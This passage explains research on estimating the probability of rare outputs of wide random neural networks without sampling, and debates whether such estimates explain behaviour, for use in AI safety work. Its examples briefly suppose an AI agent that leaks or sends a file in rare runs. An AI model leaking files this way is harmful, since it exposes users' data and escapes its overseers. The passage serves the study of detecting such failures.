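In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a network's average output without running it. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network that passes numbers through a series of layers. The researchers used untrained MLPs with random weights and assumed that the inputs followed a bell curve.

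For a single neuron, the chance of an unlikely output can be calculated from the weights and the distribution of the inputs, without sampling any inputs. Suppose a neuron multiplies two independent, normally distributed inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, by weights of 0.6 and 0.8, then adds the results. Its output has a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the chance that it exceeds 3 is about 0.13%. If the first weight were 1.2 instead, the variance would be 2.08 and the chance would be about 1.9%.

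In a deeper network, the activity no longer follows an exact bell curve. The method therefore tracks cumulants, which include the averages and variances as well as measures of how far the activity departs from a bell curve. It calculates them layer by layer up to the output.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was larger for rare events. The researchers estimated how often an output would exceed 3, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. The typical error was below 30% even for probabilities around one in 570,000, for which 5,695 runs would almost always produce no outputs above 3. But with eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

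The main limitation is that the method is designed for untrained networks, while people want to explain trained ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make complicated departures from the bell curve much more important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. The center hopes to collect this information during training but hasn't yet shown how.

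### Whether a good estimate is an explanation

Sampling can estimate a probability but doesn't explain it. Someone who runs an agent a billion times and counts 1,000 leaks knows the chance is about one in a million, but not why. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* says methods like this "merely infer the existence of a reason", whereas mechanistic estimation finds the reason in the network's structure.

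Its main example is a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this chance by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows the structure can measure the three conditions separately in about three million runs. They also know why the catastrophe is so rare and what would make it more common.

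This explanation depends on the conditions being independent. If all three always occurred together, the chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent. Activation extrapolation relies on a similar assumption about the two parts of a model's activity, and Parulekar and Liu think this is why it overestimates rare events. An estimate based on a false assumption wouldn't explain the output, even if the estimate happened to be accurate.

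Accuracy can't be the only test, because an "explanation" could simply state the answer. The Alignment Research Center therefore requires an explanation to give good estimates across many randomly chosen contexts. The statement "the agent sends the file 12% of the time" would fail on a prompt without the urgent line. This requirement is close to Woodward's demand that an explanation show what would have happened under other conditions. A large enough table of answers could still pass, so the explanation must also be roughly no longer than the description of the network.

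But the explanation may be as hard for people to understand as the network, since it is meant for an algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's complete record of a network's arithmetic had the same drawback. The calculation for random networks improves on that record by covering a whole distribution of inputs at once. It also shows how the estimate would change if any of the weights changed, and Wu and colleagues used this to train a small network to imitate another.

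If researchers can extend this kind of calculation to trained models, it could therefore explain why a rare output has the probability it does. It would not explain why the output was drawn in a particular run, because the same calculation would apply to the ten runs in which the agent leaked a file that day and to the millions in which it didn't.

The best estimate of an unlikely output's probability may not be the best explanation of that output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into one of 2²⁵⁶ codes. We can estimate the chance of a particular code at 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the result as random, even though finding a text that produces it is practically impossible. This estimate explains why the code is rare. If the code did appear, we would explain it by the text someone had entered, which the estimate doesn't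 help us find.

Importance sampling over prompts is more useful here because it finds prompts that produce the rare output. Researchers can then edit those prompts to see which parts matter. Methods that work on internal activity don't provide such prompts. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the activity their method finds may not correspond to any prompt.
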